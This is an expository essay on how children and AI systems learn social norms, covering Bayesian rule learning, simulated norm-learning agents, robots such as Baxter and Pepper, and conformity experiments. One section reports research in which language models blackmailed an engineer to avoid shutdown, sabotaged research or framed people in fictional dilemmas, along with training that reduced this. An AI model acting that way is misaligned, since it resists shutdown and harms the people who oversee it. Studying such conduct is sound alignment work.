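Some psychologists attribute findings like these to a bias that comes from simply thinking about groups. In a series of studies by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard about two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. When told that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, most children between three and twelve said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, even though nobody had mentioned a rule. The children seem to have treated a group's habit as a norm and, at the same time, limited that norm to the group.

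Partington and colleagues suspected that people limit a rule to one group when the evidence supports doing so, and tested this with a prediction from the size principle. Suppose all the known offenders belong to one group, the Glerks. If Glerks make up most of the population, this is unsurprising even if the rule binds everybody. But if they are a small minority, it would be a suspicious coincidence under a rule that binds everybody, so the rule probably binds only Glerks.

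In the first experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, roughly a third of whom wore a ribbon. Ribbons were equally common in the island's two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other islanders with ribbons were breaking the rule too, and then did the task again with hats. The offenders' group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island, depending on the participant. In the second experiment, 120 children aged five to eight did the 20% and 80% versions of the task over video calls.

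For comparison, the researchers calculated what a Bayesian learner would conclude if it initially considered a rule for one group and a rule for everyone equally likely. When the offenders' group makes up a fifth of the island's population, four examples favour the one-group rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴).

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Model: rule binds everyone | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Children who did so |
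|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers shifted in the predicted direction. The children's answers barely shifted overall, but the results differed by age. Seven- and eight-year-olds confined the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of trials when that group was a small minority and 18% when it was a large majority. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 8% and 15%, so they mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size. These percentages exclude the 22% of children's trials in which the child did not apply the rule even to another member of the offenders' group. When asked to state the rule, children were more likely to describe it as a rule for one group if that group was small, and the researchers report that this held for the younger children who gave a clear answer.

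Both adults and children applied the rule more widely than the model did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favours inclusive rules, and that this prior appears early in childhood. If they are right, this is evidence against the idea that merely thinking about groups makes people limit whom a norm applies to.

The first half of that conclusion seems to overstate how well the model fits the adults' answers. To produce their 28% in the 20% condition, the prior would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1, but to produce their 48% in the 80% condition, it would have to be only a little over 2 to 1, so no single prior fits both. The adults responded to group size, but far less than they should have if the four examples were independent. Perhaps they treated the four cases in one video as closer to a single piece of evidence,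 which is reasonable if the same person picked them all. Averaging over people with very different priors would also make the effect of group size look smaller.

In an earlier paper, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), the same researchers argued that comparing children's answers with random guessing is the wrong test of bias, since a learner with some evidence for a narrow rule should choose it more often than chance. Their meta-analysis of 1,369 children aged four to thirteen suggested that the children were responding appropriately to the evidence.

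Three-year-olds excused outsiders from the rules of a game, while five-year-olds applied a rule about ribbons to everyone on an island. But the two experiments put children in different positions. In the game experiment, the children belonged to a group, and the researchers recorded whom they corrected. In the island experiment, the children belonged to neither group, and an adult asked them directly what the rule was. A child can think a rule applies to a stranger without enforcing it. Partington and colleagues caution that their results concern neutral rules about clothing and may not carry over to other cultures or to rules with moral content.

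An AI system that is new to a workplace faces the same problem, and a prior in favour of inclusive rules would often mislead it, because many workplace rules depend on a person's role. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. If the system sees a manager rebuke two trainees for using the loading dock, it should check how many of the people who use the dock are trainees before concluding that nobody may use it.

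### Evidence from people who keep the rule

So far the learner has been told which acts were breaches. In a well-run office or household, a newcomer may see few breaches but can still learn a lot from what people refrain from doing.

Suppose a lawn lies between the car park and the front door, and people who feel free to take the shortcut across it do so half the time. A newcomer watches five people in a row go round by the path. The probability of this is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, if there is no rule, and 1 if there is a rule that everyone keeps. The five detours are therefore 32 times more likely if there is a rule, even though nobody has stated it or shown disapproval.

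Whether that settles the matter depends partly on the prior. If the newcomer had put the chance of such a rule at 5%, the five refusals would raise it to about 63%, and it would take nine to get past 95%. If people break even real rules 5% of the time, one person walking across the grass reduces the odds on the rule by a factor of ten without eliminating it. It also matters how tempting the shortcut is. If the lawn is muddy and people would cross it only once in a hundred times even without a rule, each refusal raises the odds on the rule by only about 1%.

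Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built simulated agents that learn norms in this way in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). They started from a Markov game, a standard model of several agents in a shared environment. The agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward.

In their game, agents gain 1 point for each apple they gather and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so somebody has to clean it. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory but don't physically keep anyone out. Each agent also looks like one of three types, which the researchers call cleaners, farmers and egalitarians.

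To this they added norms, which makes it a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm here is a function v that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Each agent has a probability for every candidate norm, representing its belief that all the agents comply with it nearly all the time. It also has a cost C(v) for breaking a norm, which the designers set. In simplified form, the agent tries to maximise

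R′ = R − Σ P(v) C(v) v(history)

where R is its ordinary reward. An agent that is fairly sure of a norm therefore loses more by breaking it than one that doubts it exists.

The candidate norms come in two forms. A prohibition rules out actions with a certain effect, such as stepping onto a square that has an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, if the river is more than 30% dirty and you look like a cleaner, you must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers combined conditions and thresholds to produce 68 candidates, and gave each a prior of 5%.

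To learn from what another agent does, the learner needs to know how likely that action would be if a given norm were in force. It works this out by planning on the other agent's behalf. For each candidate v, it estimates the expected total reward Q of each action open to an agent that respects v. As in inverse reinforcement learning, it then assumes that the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Finally, it updates each candidate by Bayes' rule:

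new P(v) ∝ P(action | history, state, v) × old P(v)

An agent can either pick an apple, worth 1, or do something worth 0. With no norm, it picks the apple about 73% of the time. If a norm subtracts 1 from the value of picking the apple, the two options are equally good and the agent picks it half the time. Refusing the apple is about 1.9 times as likely with the norm as without it, so five refusals favour the norm by about 22 to 1. This is a little weaker than the 32 to 1 in the lawn example because the formula allows for agents that break rules.

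### How quickly the simulated agents learned

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms, and the researchers averaged the results over 13 runs. The learner adopted a norm once the norm's probability reached 95%. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions. The two approaches weren't compared directly on the same task. The learner also had a considerable advantage, because it started with an accurate model of its environment and a list of 68 possible norms that included the correct ones.

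It also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had adopted an average of 83% of the norms in force, but these made up only 32% of all the norms it had adopted. When just one norm was in force, that norm made up 6%. The learner had something like the promiscuous normativity of three-year-olds, though for different reasons. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the learner never saw agents move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden then. The researchers call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition.

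Other false norms came from a shortcut in the calculation. The 68 candidates can be combined in 2⁶⁸ ways, about 3 × 10²⁰, which is far too many to consider, so the program evaluates each candidate as if it were the only norm. If agents clean the river whenever it is over 30% dirty, they also clean it when it is over 40% dirty, and the program counts their behaviour as evidence for both rules. In a full Bayesian calculation, the first rule would explain the behaviour and leave little reason to believe the second.

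The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase a cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this obligation averaged only 40%, because it had taken failed attempts as a sign that no obligation existed. The children who heard "Oops!" were better at allowing for accidents.

### Newcomers, and norms that nobody began with

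A norm lasts only if newcomers learn it before everyone who knows it has left. To test this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans. They started with six agents, two of each of three types, and replaced each one that died with a novice of the same type. Three of the original six knew the norms.

The prohibition on taking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since a newcomer could watch five others follow it. Obligations were less durable. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and even with lifespans of 600 steps, the cleaning rule did not reliably persist, and the whole group eventually forgot it.

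The group lost the useful cleaning rule partly because of how agents handled uncertainty. Every agent was built to favor complying with the norms it believed in. But agents in this experiment drew a set of norms at random every 10 steps, in proportion to their probabilities, and followed those instead of waiting for 95% confidence. A cleaner on its way to the river might draw a set without the cleaning rule and go back to picking apples, which gave agents watching it less reason to believe in the rule.

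The researchers then put three novices together with no experienced agent, and the novices still converged on a shared set of norms. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rules were real. Many of these norms, such as not moving while facing east, had no function.

This follows from each learner's assumption that the others already know the norms for certain. The assumption makes the method fast, because the learner does not have to work out what each of the others believes. It is roughly true among experienced agents but false among novices, who copy one another's guesses and so appear to confirm them. Something similar could happen in an office where several copies of one AI system work side by side. If one begins to add a pointless line to every report, the others may read this as office policy and do the same, and the first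 copy will then take their behaviour as confirmation of its own habit. Such a system should treat its copies' behaviour as much weaker evidence than the behaviour of the people it works for.

### What limits the method

The assumption of shared norms also fails when a group is divided. If half the residents of a building think bicycles belong in the hallway and the other half think they don't, a learner that looks for one norm kept by all will either find none or adopt the norm of whichever half it saw first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model can represent norms that differ by role, but only because each agent's role is visible and the model's list of rules includes some that mention role. In their simulation a farmer's colour shows its role, but people's roles are often harder to see.

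Computation is another limit. The learner replans for other agents under each candidate norm, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs fewer observations but takes longer to run. Their agents also see everything everyone does. A robot in a real house would miss most of what people do, and it couldn't tell whether someone had passed up a shortcut or never noticed it.

The list of candidates is probably the hardest part to use outside the simulation. A learner can't adopt a norm that isn't on its list, however much evidence there is for it. These agents could never learn to greet a cleaner by watching others, because none of the 68 rules involves greeting. Adding more conditions would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and each new candidate is another chance for the learner to infer a norm that doesn't exist.

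Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could fill this gap. A norm could be written as an ordinary sentence, and a language model could judge whether some behaviour complies with it or estimate in advance how plausible it is. The learner could then consider far more rules than anyone could write by hand. It would still have to infer which rules are in force from other people's compliance, for example by noticing that everyone takes the path instead of crossing the lawn, and language models have so far made weak use of such evidence.

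## Learning norms from instruction and reasons

A newcomer can learn that a lawn is off limits by watching people walk round it, or by being told. One sentence can replace days of watching and convey what behaviour rarely reveals, such as who is exempt, when the rule lapses and why people care about it. But the learner still has to interpret the words, because "We don't walk on the grass" may state a rule or describe one family's habits.

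### Naming the game

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on norms that adults teach in words. In one task, loosely modelled on pool, an adult used a wooden bat to push a building block across a board and into a gutter at one end. She called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated that as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both methods as equally good and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

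The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, and counted normative protests ("It does not go like this!") separately from imperative protests ("Take the stick!"). The three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when tipping the board was a mistake. The two-year-olds did not, and the effect of the rule was clear across both ages only when the researchers included imperative protests. Since Max did the same thing in both conditions, the extra imperative protests are still some evidence that two-year-olds noticed a mistake.

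This comparison can't isolate the effect of the name, because the adult also marked one method as a slip and Max also announced that he was joining in. In a cleaner second study, all the children learned a game in which a red and blue block served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the blue side came up. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The three-year-olds objected if he had said that he would dax too, but hardly ever if he had said that he would rather build. His movements and the objects were identical, so a child who ignored his words could not have distinguished the two cases. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern with a simpler game, but they did not use normative language.

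Children who more readily corrected Max's practical mistakes in the warm-up also protested more in the games (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age), so differences in protest partly reflect boldness.

Game rules may not be a good stand-in for other norms. The rules of daxing are constitutive: they create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess make a piece of wood count as a queen. Someone who tips the board is arguably not daxing at all, so a child who objects may be correcting a label, as they would if somebody called a cat a dog. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that such rules are not social norms, and that the game studies therefore provide limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also examines how much this method can reveal.

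But Max had announced that he was joining in, which gave the children something to hold him to. The objection is stronger about scope. The rules of daxing apply only to people who play, while table manners apply to a dinner guest even if he announces that he is doing something else.

### "This is how it's done"

A parent can say "Please take your boots off" or "Boots come off at the door." The first is a request from one person to one child about one pair of boots, and it no longer applies once the child complies. The second is a generic, a statement about a kind of thing or act. It mentions no speaker, listener or time, so its grammar suits a norm, which is also general. It applies to visitors and the parent as well as the child, and tomorrow as well as today, so it gives the child grounds for telling an uncle to take his boots off.

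Children use generic statements themselves, such as "It does not go like this!", whereas "Take the stick!" is a request. Psychologists have also found that slight cues in wording can be enough for children to infer an arbitrary rule.

Children can learn a norm without generic wording. In a 2011 study by Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds protested violations even when they had heard no normative language. Generic wording probably matters most when an act has an obvious practical purpose. A child who sees someone wipe a knife before cutting bread may think the knife was dirty, and "You always wipe the knife first" would correct that impression.

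Generic wording also leaves unclear where a rule comes from. If one housemate tells a robot "Boots come off at the door", the others may never have agreed to the rule. With a request, it is at least clear who to disagree with. A robot should therefore remember who told it a generic rule and treat the statement as one person's testimony about the household.

### Reasons and bare commands

Suppose the parent adds that the floor has just been varnished. The child can now work out that the dog should stay outside too and that the rule will lapse when the varnish dries, neither of which follows from the command or the generic. A reason helps the learner apply a rule to cases that nobody mentioned, but the learner can also make mistakes in using it, such as deciding too early that the floor is dry.

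Psychologists contrast induction, in which a parent explains how an act affects other people, with power assertion, which relies on orders, threats or force. In 1967 Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported a study of American children aged about twelve. Among the middle-class children, those whose mothers used more induction and less power assertion tended to score higher on measures of moral development, such as guilt after wrongdoing and willingness to admit it. These measures bear on what a child does when nobody is checking. The researchers found few such links among working-class children.

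The finding is a correlation and could have several causes. An easygoing child gives a parent time to explain, while a defiant one may get orders because explanations have already failed. Parents who explain may also be warmer or less hurried, and they share genes with their children. Because the study compared discipline and conduct at a single age, it can't show that the explanations came first or that they produced later compliance.

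### Belief as an interval

Early systems that learned norms from people made almost no use of reasons. They took in answers, corrections and rules, and their designers were mainly concerned with how far to trust this input. Several used Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that represents belief as an interval.

The theory starts with a set of possible answers to a question and distributes a total "mass" of 1 among them. Unlike ordinary probability, it can assign mass to a group of answers without dividing it among them. The belief in an answer is the mass that specifically supports it. Its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, or 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The interval runs from belief to plausibility.

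For example, a learner might have to decide whether eating on a bus is "allowed" or "forbidden". It trusts each speaker to a degree of 0.9. When someone says "You may eat on the bus", it puts 0.9 on "allowed" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Then a second person says "Do not eat on the bus."

To combine the two, the learner multiplies their masses. "Allowed" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, "forbidden" gets 0.09, and 0.01 stays uncommitted. The remaining 0.81 represents both speakers being right, which is impossible, so the learner discards it and divides the other three masses by their sum, 0.19. The result is about 0.47 for each answer, with 0.05 uncommitted.

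| What the learner has heard | Interval for "allowed" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | [0, 1] |
| One person says eating is allowed | [0.9, 1] |
| Two people say it is allowed | [0.99, 1] |
| One says it is allowed, another that it is forbidden | [0.47, 0.53] |

A single probability of 0.5 could describe both the first row and the last. The interval distinguishes ignorance, in which case a robot should ask someone, from conflict, in which case it needs to find out who disagrees and why. A Bayesian learner can make the same distinction by keeping a spread of probabilities instead of one number, but it needs a prior, which Dempster-Shafer theory does not require.

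### Learning what a place permits

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle used such intervals in a program that learns what people may do in a given place. Their data came from an experiment in which 360 people looked at pictures of places and judged whether various acts were permitted, prescribed or prohibited there. The program took in one person's answers at a time. After each person, it updated its belief to a weighted average of the old belief and the belief supported by the new answers, and it updated plausibility the same way.

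The researchers simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom. One always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the doorway. In the human data, 42% of people thought talking was permitted in the library, and 100% thought it was permitted in the boardroom. The agent that knew its location ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library, which contains the true share. The unsure agent ended with [0.57, 0.78], which doesn't. Its interval was also narrower, because it had counted the answers it received at the doorway as evidence about both rooms.

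The program handled missing data well as long as the agent could reliably identify its location. The data included no judgments about drinking in the library. The reliable agent's interval for that behavior stayed at [0, 1], while the unsure agent's moved to [0.29, 0.89].

A less obvious weakness is that the method treats conduct as endorsement. If a person is quiet in the library, the program may count that as support for a norm of being quiet, even though the person may have nothing to say. The test avoided this problem because participants answered a direct question about what was permitted.

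*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) later used a similar representation in Pepper, a humanoid robot that learned by asking. In each new scene, Pepper asked a human partner which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The first answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], and later answers could revise it. Asking is a sensible way to learn an unknown norm, but this starting point loses the main advantage of intervals, because a single "yes" produces the greatest possible certainty even though the person may have misheard the question.

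### "No Baxter, that's mine!"

Whether an action is allowed often depends on who owns the object, which a picture of a room doesn't show. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system for Baxter, a two-armed robot, that learns rules and who owns what at the same time. When Baxter was about to discard a red object and its user said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the program inferred that the object belonged to the user and that, for that reason, Baxter must not throw it away. It also correctly predicted that the other red objects were the user's, so Baxter left them alone too.

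The program writes norms as short conditional rules, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone", and permits any action the rules don't forbid. It also stores the probability that each person owns each object. If the probability that somebody owns a wallet is 0.75, the program treats throwing the wallet away as forbidden to a degree of 0.75, and follows the rule if that number exceeds a threshold the user sets.

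The program can learn a rule from examples or from a direct statement. Given an example of something forbidden, it starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds conditions until the rule covers few of the objects the program is allowed to handle. When a rule is stated, the program assumes that people may leave out conditions but don't state a rule narrower than the one they mean. "Don't touch my stuff!" might be short for "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it is hardly ever meant to protect everyone's belongings. The program will therefore narrow a stated rule to fit exceptions it already knows, but won't broaden it.

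A prohibition can also suggest that an object has an owner. If Baxter knows that it mustn't discard people's property and somebody stops it from discarding a can, the can probably belongs to someone. But the can might fall under a rule Baxter hasn't learned yet. Tan and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose between these explanations. If the current rules wrongly predict more than 10% of what people have permitted or forbidden, the program looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about owners.

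They tested the program in simulation with 20 blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each, and averaged the results over 100 trials. A program that treated everything as allowed would get about 58% of permissions right. With examples covering half the objects, the learned rules got about 94.5% right when ownership was known for certain and 84% when it was uncertain. With examples covering a quarter of the objects, the figures were 79% and 76%. In another test, the system had to throw away everything it was allowed to and received a correction after each error. It made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a program that did not learn.

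When the system had few examples or was unsure who owned what, it often learned rules that differed considerably from the real ones, even though they predicted many permissions correctly. For example, a rule against touching blocks in the left corner works as long as one person keeps all her blocks there. Direct instruction is useful because a person can correct the wrong rule in one sentence.

But the system accepts users' claims without checking them. In a demonstration, a second user asked Baxter to throw away an object that it attributed to the first user. Baxter refused and apologised. The second user then said that he alone owned the object, and Baxter threw it away when asked. The program could not weigh the new claim against the old one or consider that a user might lie. Tan and colleagues also note that it learns norms only for its own actions and has no concept of borrowing.

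### Keeping "people do" apart from "people should"

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that learns norms from ordinary English sentences. It converts each sentence into a frame with slots for the behaviour, the place, how common the behaviour is, and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. "People sometimes steal" fills the frequency slot, and "You should not steal" fills the permission slot. The program can therefore represent an act as both common and wrong, which a method that infers approval from what people do can't.

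The program fills the permission slot by mapping "should" and "must" to obligatory, "can" and "may" to optional, and "do not" to impermissible. It treats a plain imperative, such as "Sit in church", as an obligation. Each sentence then counts as evidence with a mass of 0.9, as in the bus example.

Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that didn't, including near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library." It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These answers mainly show that the program can store and retrieve what it reads, because the questions concerned norms in the training sentences and used fixed wordings that it could parse.

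It also interprets instructions quite literally. From "You should eat in the kitchen" it learns that people in the kitchen must eat, whereas the speaker probably meant that people who want to eat should do it there. Strictly separating frequency from permission also means missing some prohibitions. A parent who tells a child on a bus "People don't eat here" is usually forbidding it, and most children would understand that.

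In another example, a bus driver and a sign say that eating is fine, two friends say not to, and a stranger says that you should. The program ends with the interval [0.47, 0.48] for both "optional" and "impermissible". These intervals are very narrow even though the question is unsettled, because their width reflects only how much testimony the program has received. The program also gives the stranger as much weight as the driver, who presumably knows the bus company's rules. It records the source of each sentence, so a later version could weight sources differently.

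Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their system cannot reject a bad norm. If enough people teach it a racial stereotype, it will treat the stereotype as true. They argue that a system would need moral standards that don't depend on what people teach it.

### Teaching language models why

Current language models can read all these sentences without hand-written rules, so the question is now which kind of teaching carries over to situations the teacher didn't foresee. A developer can also train copies of one model on similar conduct, giving some copies reasons for it and others none, a comparison that is impossible with families.

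Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did roughly this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had found that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it sabotaged research, blackmailed someone or framed someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

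| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics and its values | about 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the advice data doesn't resemble the test. A user asks whether to break a norm or evade oversight for a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives a considered answer but never faces the temptation itself. Kutasov and colleagues report that this training also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they trained on dilemmas close to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations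 than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results favour teaching reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers got the better answers to the dilemmas by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective set told the model to be transparent, to object openly to unjust rules and to leave final decisions to humans. The answers may therefore have differed in caution and tone as well as in reasoning.

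One variation suggests that including advice is not enough. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values, the misconduct rate was 19%. The result apparently depended on how good the advice was, and advice can include poor reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well and the narration explains why. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They say they don't fully understand why such methods work. The evidence comes from one developer's tests of its own models, mostly in invented scenarios.

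It also concerns moral norms, which can be explained with reasons. Many conventions can be explained only in part. Somebody can explain that mourners dress alike to show respect, but not why the colour is black, so a model couldn't work out from the explanation what to wear at a funeral in another country.

The reasons a model states are also an unreliable sign of what it has learned. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on examples of people breaking norms about fairness and cheating. The models' choices moved away from the norms, and their usual justifications shifted from complying with safety rules to self-interest. Instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, could override this. If a few lines of text can change a model's justifications, a good explanation is weak evidence that the model will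 act on it elsewhere.

A better test would use cases where following the rule and following the reason lead to different actions. For example, a household assistant might learn to keep boots off the floor because the varnish is fresh. It should then also stop a visitor in clean slippers if they would mark the varnish, and it should allow boots once the varnish has dried.

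## Learning norms from agreement and majority behaviour

One person may be wrong about a rule or may be describing only their own habits, so a learner has good reason to check what everyone else does. But a majority can influence a newcomer in several ways. Suppose a girl on her first day at nursery sees all the other children hang their coats on the low pegs. She may conclude that the high pegs are loose, which is a fact about the pegs, or that coats belong on the low ones, which is a norm. Or she may have no view about the pegs and just not want to be the odd one out.

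A child who sees others hang their coats on low pegs may copy them for different reasons, and her later behaviour will depend on the reason. If she thought the high pegs were loose, she will use one as soon as she finds that it holds. If she inferred a norm, she will tell a newcomer who uses a high peg that his coat is in the wrong place. If she was only fitting in, she will hang her coat wherever she likes when nobody is around. Researchers can therefore separate these influences by varying who is watching, what depends on the child's answer, and whether she gets a chance to correct somebody else.

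### Answers in public and in private

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several of his assistants, posing as participants, had all given the same obviously wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer in about a third of these trials.

Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, adapted Asch's conformity experiment for four-year-olds without asking any child to lie. They tested 24 groups of four children who knew each other from kindergarten. Each child sat in a booth with a picture book. One page showed a large, a medium and a small version of an animal ("daddy", "mommy" and "baby"), and the facing page showed one of the three again. The children took turns saying aloud which one it was. In 12 of the 18 trials, one child's book differed from the other three, so she heard three classmates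 sincerely give an answer that was wrong for her book before giving her own.

These children were right about 97% of the time when the books matched. When the books differed, they gave the majority's answer in 37.5% of trials, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once. Girls conformed about twice as often as boys, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment, and Haun and Tomasello have no satisfactory explanation for it.

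In the second experiment, with 18 new groups, a lamp in each booth signalled whether the child should answer aloud or point silently so that only the experimenter could see. The child heard the classmates' answers either way. Children gave the majority's answer in 31.5% of conflict trials when they spoke and 9.3% when they pointed. If they had taken their classmates' answers as information, privacy should have made no difference, so most of the conformity seems to have been social.

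Speaking and pointing differ in more than privacy, which weakens this comparison. A child who has just heard "mommy" three times may repeat the word without meaning to, and this would affect speech more than pointing. The private answers may also reflect a slight informational influence. Children pointed to the remaining wrong animal in 4.6% of trials, about half as often as to the majority's choice, whereas careless errors should have been split evenly between the two.

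Other experiments also suggest that young children often go along with a group without changing their minds. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes a study by Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris in which children wrongly picked the line that a majority of adults had called the longest. When they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw themselves. Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014), in *Children conform the behavior of peers*, report that children who already had a working strategy switched about half the time to one that several peers demonstrated, while the two other great ape species tested almost never switched. The children switched much more often when the peers were still in the room.

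A majority also deserves more weight on some questions than on others. If everybody in a town calls a tool a "dax", that is the right word for it there because their usage makes it right, but they may all be wrong about whether the tool floats. Children seem to be sensitive to this difference. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, Pham and Buchsbaum (2020) tested 250 four- and five-year-olds and found a stronger preference for the majority's view in a language task than in a task about causes.

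### Two people doing the same thing

Children in the picture-book experiments could see the right answer, but a child watching people do something unfamiliar may not be able to. The number of people who do it is then a clue to whether it is a custom.

In *Stick to the script*, Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013) showed videos to 259 American children aged three to six. Before the video, an experimenter said either "She always does it this way" or "She gets pegs up." The child then watched an actor use a wooden mallet and a pegboard in a fixed, rather odd sequence, and the researchers scored how many of six features the child reproduced. Afterwards the children explained why they had or hadn't done the same. The last two columns cover the 124 children whose answers fell into one of two clear types, and give the share who said they had copied and cited a social requirement.

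| What the children saw | Mean copying score (of 6) | Cited a requirement after "She gets pegs up" | Cited a requirement after "She always does it this way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor, twice | 2.48 | 14% | 26% |
| Two actors in turn, once each | 3.15 | 30% | 53% |
| Two actors in unison, once | 3.89 | 39% | 69% |
| Two actors in unison, twice | 3.96 | 33% | 56% |

Children copied two actors more closely than one, and copied most closely when the two acted in unison. Repeating the synchronised demonstration made no difference, so the effect doesn't come from seeing the sequence more often. The wording reliably affected copying only when there was a single actor. In that case, "She always does it this way" raised the average score from 2.00 to 3.05, about the same as when two actors demonstrated in turn.

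This pattern makes sense for a learner who is looking for conventions. Two people acting separately may use the same method because it works, but if they lift the same pegs at the same moment, they must be following a shared script. However, synchronised movement is also more striking, and children may have watched it more closely. The children's explanations favour the first interpretation, though they gave them after copying and may have been justifying what they had done. The effect is also not universal, since the joint-action study described earlier found no increase in copying when two people performed a useless step together.

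### When agreement makes the norm

In the cases so far, any norm existed before the child arrived. People can also create a norm by agreeing on it, as when children settle the rules of a game before they play. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) tested whether three-year-olds understand this and whom they think an agreement binds.

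In the first experiment, 64 children sat at a table with four puppets. One puppet proposed a rule for a game, for instance that a toy ladybug may sleep in one box but not the other. Two other puppets agreed, and the child could agree too. The last puppet, the protagonist, did one of four things, depending on the child's group: it agreed, insisted on the opposite rule, slept through the discussion, or announced that it wasn't taking part. Later it put the ladybug in the forbidden box, and the researchers counted in how many of four trials the child objected by appealing to the rule.

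Children objected in 0.94 trials on average when the puppet had agreed to the rule, compared with 0.13 when it had insisted on the opposite rule and 0.19 both when it had been asleep and when it had opted out. The puppet acted identically each time, so the children must have taken account of its earlier behaviour. Children who had agreed more actively themselves also objected more.

The children's silence towards the dissenter could mean that the norm bound everyone except the dissenter, or that the dissent had prevented any norm from forming. To find out which, Schmidt and colleagues tested 32 more children with a larger group. Eight puppets and the child favoured one box, and one puppet disagreed. Then either the dissenter or a puppet that had agreed broke the rule. On average, children objected in 0.44 of four trials when a puppet that had agreed broke it, and never when the dissenter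 did. The difference was not significant, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a single dissenter stops three-year-olds from seeing any norm, even against a majority of 90%.

That conclusion seems too strong for the data. With 16 children in each group and so little protest, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the difference it found is in the direction we would expect if children thought the norm bound only those who had agreed. A safer conclusion is that dissent weakened the norm for everyone and that the children showed no sign of applying majority rule. Morgan, Laland and Harris (2015) found something similar with questions of fact. Three- and four-year-olds revised their decisions in response to a unanimous group but not a majority of 90%.

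Nine votes out of ten fail to establish a norm, although a single demonstration can be enough for a child of the same age. Someone who confidently demonstrates an unfamiliar act gives the child no reason to think that anyone does it differently, whereas a proposal followed by "No, we play it the other way" shows that the question is still open. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that the votes may fail because three-year-olds find it hard to keep two conflicting views of the same thing in mind. Children begin to prefer majority rule for political decisions at about age nine.

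### A group's custom or a grown-up's word

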